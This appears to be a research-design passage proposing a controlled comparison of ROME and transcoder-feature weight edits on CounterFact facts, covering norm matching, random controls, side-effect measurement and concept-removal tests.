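A direct test would vary only the source of the edit. Qwen-3 4B is a convenient model because its transcoder directions should need no rescaling. All the edits should change W_out in the same layer. MEMIT and AlphaEdit can both edit a single layer, although they normally edit several.

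Comparing a feature edit in a late layer with a ROME edit in an early one would mostly measure the effect of the layer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found that ROME's edits carry over to fewer rephrased prompts in higher layers, where the keys for the original and rephrased prompts are less alike. Depth also affects how much of the added vector's direction remains at the end of the model. In *Through the Looking Glass*, a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, and one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. Repeating the experiment at two or three depths would show whether the ranking of the methods changes.

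The facts can come from CounterFact. For each fact, standard ROME computes a trigger and an added vector. The feature edit takes its trigger from a few features that fire on the subject's last token, because *SCAN* found these features the most specific. All of them should receive the same added vector, δ, so that the edit has rank one, like ROME's. To compute δ, the researcher can take the decoder direction of a feature that supports the new answer and subtract that of a feature that supports the old one.

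Crossing the two triggers with the two vectors shows which part makes a difference, and two random controls complete the set:

| Edit | Trigger | Added vector |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Subject's key | ROME's optimised vector |
| Feature trigger only | Transcoder features | ROME's optimised vector |
| Feature vector only | Subject's key | Decoder directions |
| Full feature edit | Transcoder features | Decoder directions |
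| Random direction | Transcoder features | Random vector |
| Random trigger | Unrelated features that fire equally often | ROME's optimised vector |

A random direction drawn uniformly from the whole space may have little effect on any later layer, which would make it too easy to beat. The researcher should also try decoder directions from unrelated features, because the model uses those.

All the updates should have the same norm, meaning the same sum of squared weight changes, so that they don't differ merely in strength. The norm of a rank-one update u rᵀ is the length of u times the length of r. If ROME's update has a norm of 0.4 and the feature edit has one of 0.2, the researcher doubles δ. If a feature always fires on the same hidden vector and both methods add the same vector, the least-squares edit differs from ROME's only in scale, so matching the norms would make the two identical.

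But equal norms don't guarantee equal effects. A change along a direction that h rarely takes does little on ordinary text, while an equally large change along a common direction alters every token. *Through the Looking Glass* notes that any edit will take hold if it is strong enough and do no harm if it is weak enough. The researcher should therefore also vary the strength of each edit and compare the damage at equal efficacy. This would show whether transcoder features improve the trade-off between efficacy and damage or only exchange one for the other, which TCPE's factual results leave open.

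The test for damage must cover neighbouring subjects and also other facts about the same subject, which ROME's key does not tell apart. KL divergence on ordinary text would catch small side effects that factual questions miss. Either all the methods should have the same gate, like the one in *SCAN*, or none should have one.

Two measurements would help explain a failed weight edit. The first is a run in which separate code adds the exact target change T(x) at every token. If that run works and the weight edit doesn't, the problem is in the readout. If both fail, either the features were a poor choice or the transcoder misdescribes the layer. The second measurement is the unexplained share U for each trigger on held-out text. Reporting results separately for features that pass the neuron test in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* would also be useful, since these features should be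 easier to translate.

The researcher should choose features, thresholds and ridge terms on one set of facts and report results on another. With 500 facts in the second set, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points. That is small enough to detect a gap like the one between ROME and TCPE in specificity, and testing every method on the same facts makes the comparison more precise. The researcher could then try longer runs of 10, 100 and 1,000 edits, with all features taken from the unedited model.

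Tests on single facts favour ROME, which was designed to change them. A second part of the experiment should therefore remove whole concepts, a task on which PISCES has already beaten MEMIT and AlphaEdit. PISCES would be the main method to compare against. A comparison with *Steer2Edit*, which needs only a steering vector, would show whether a feature works better than a simple difference between average activations. This part needs the random controls just as much. If removing a feature's decoder direction weakens the concept no more than removing an unrelated feature's direction with the same trigger and norm, the edit works by disrupting the layer, and the feature's label does not explain its effect.
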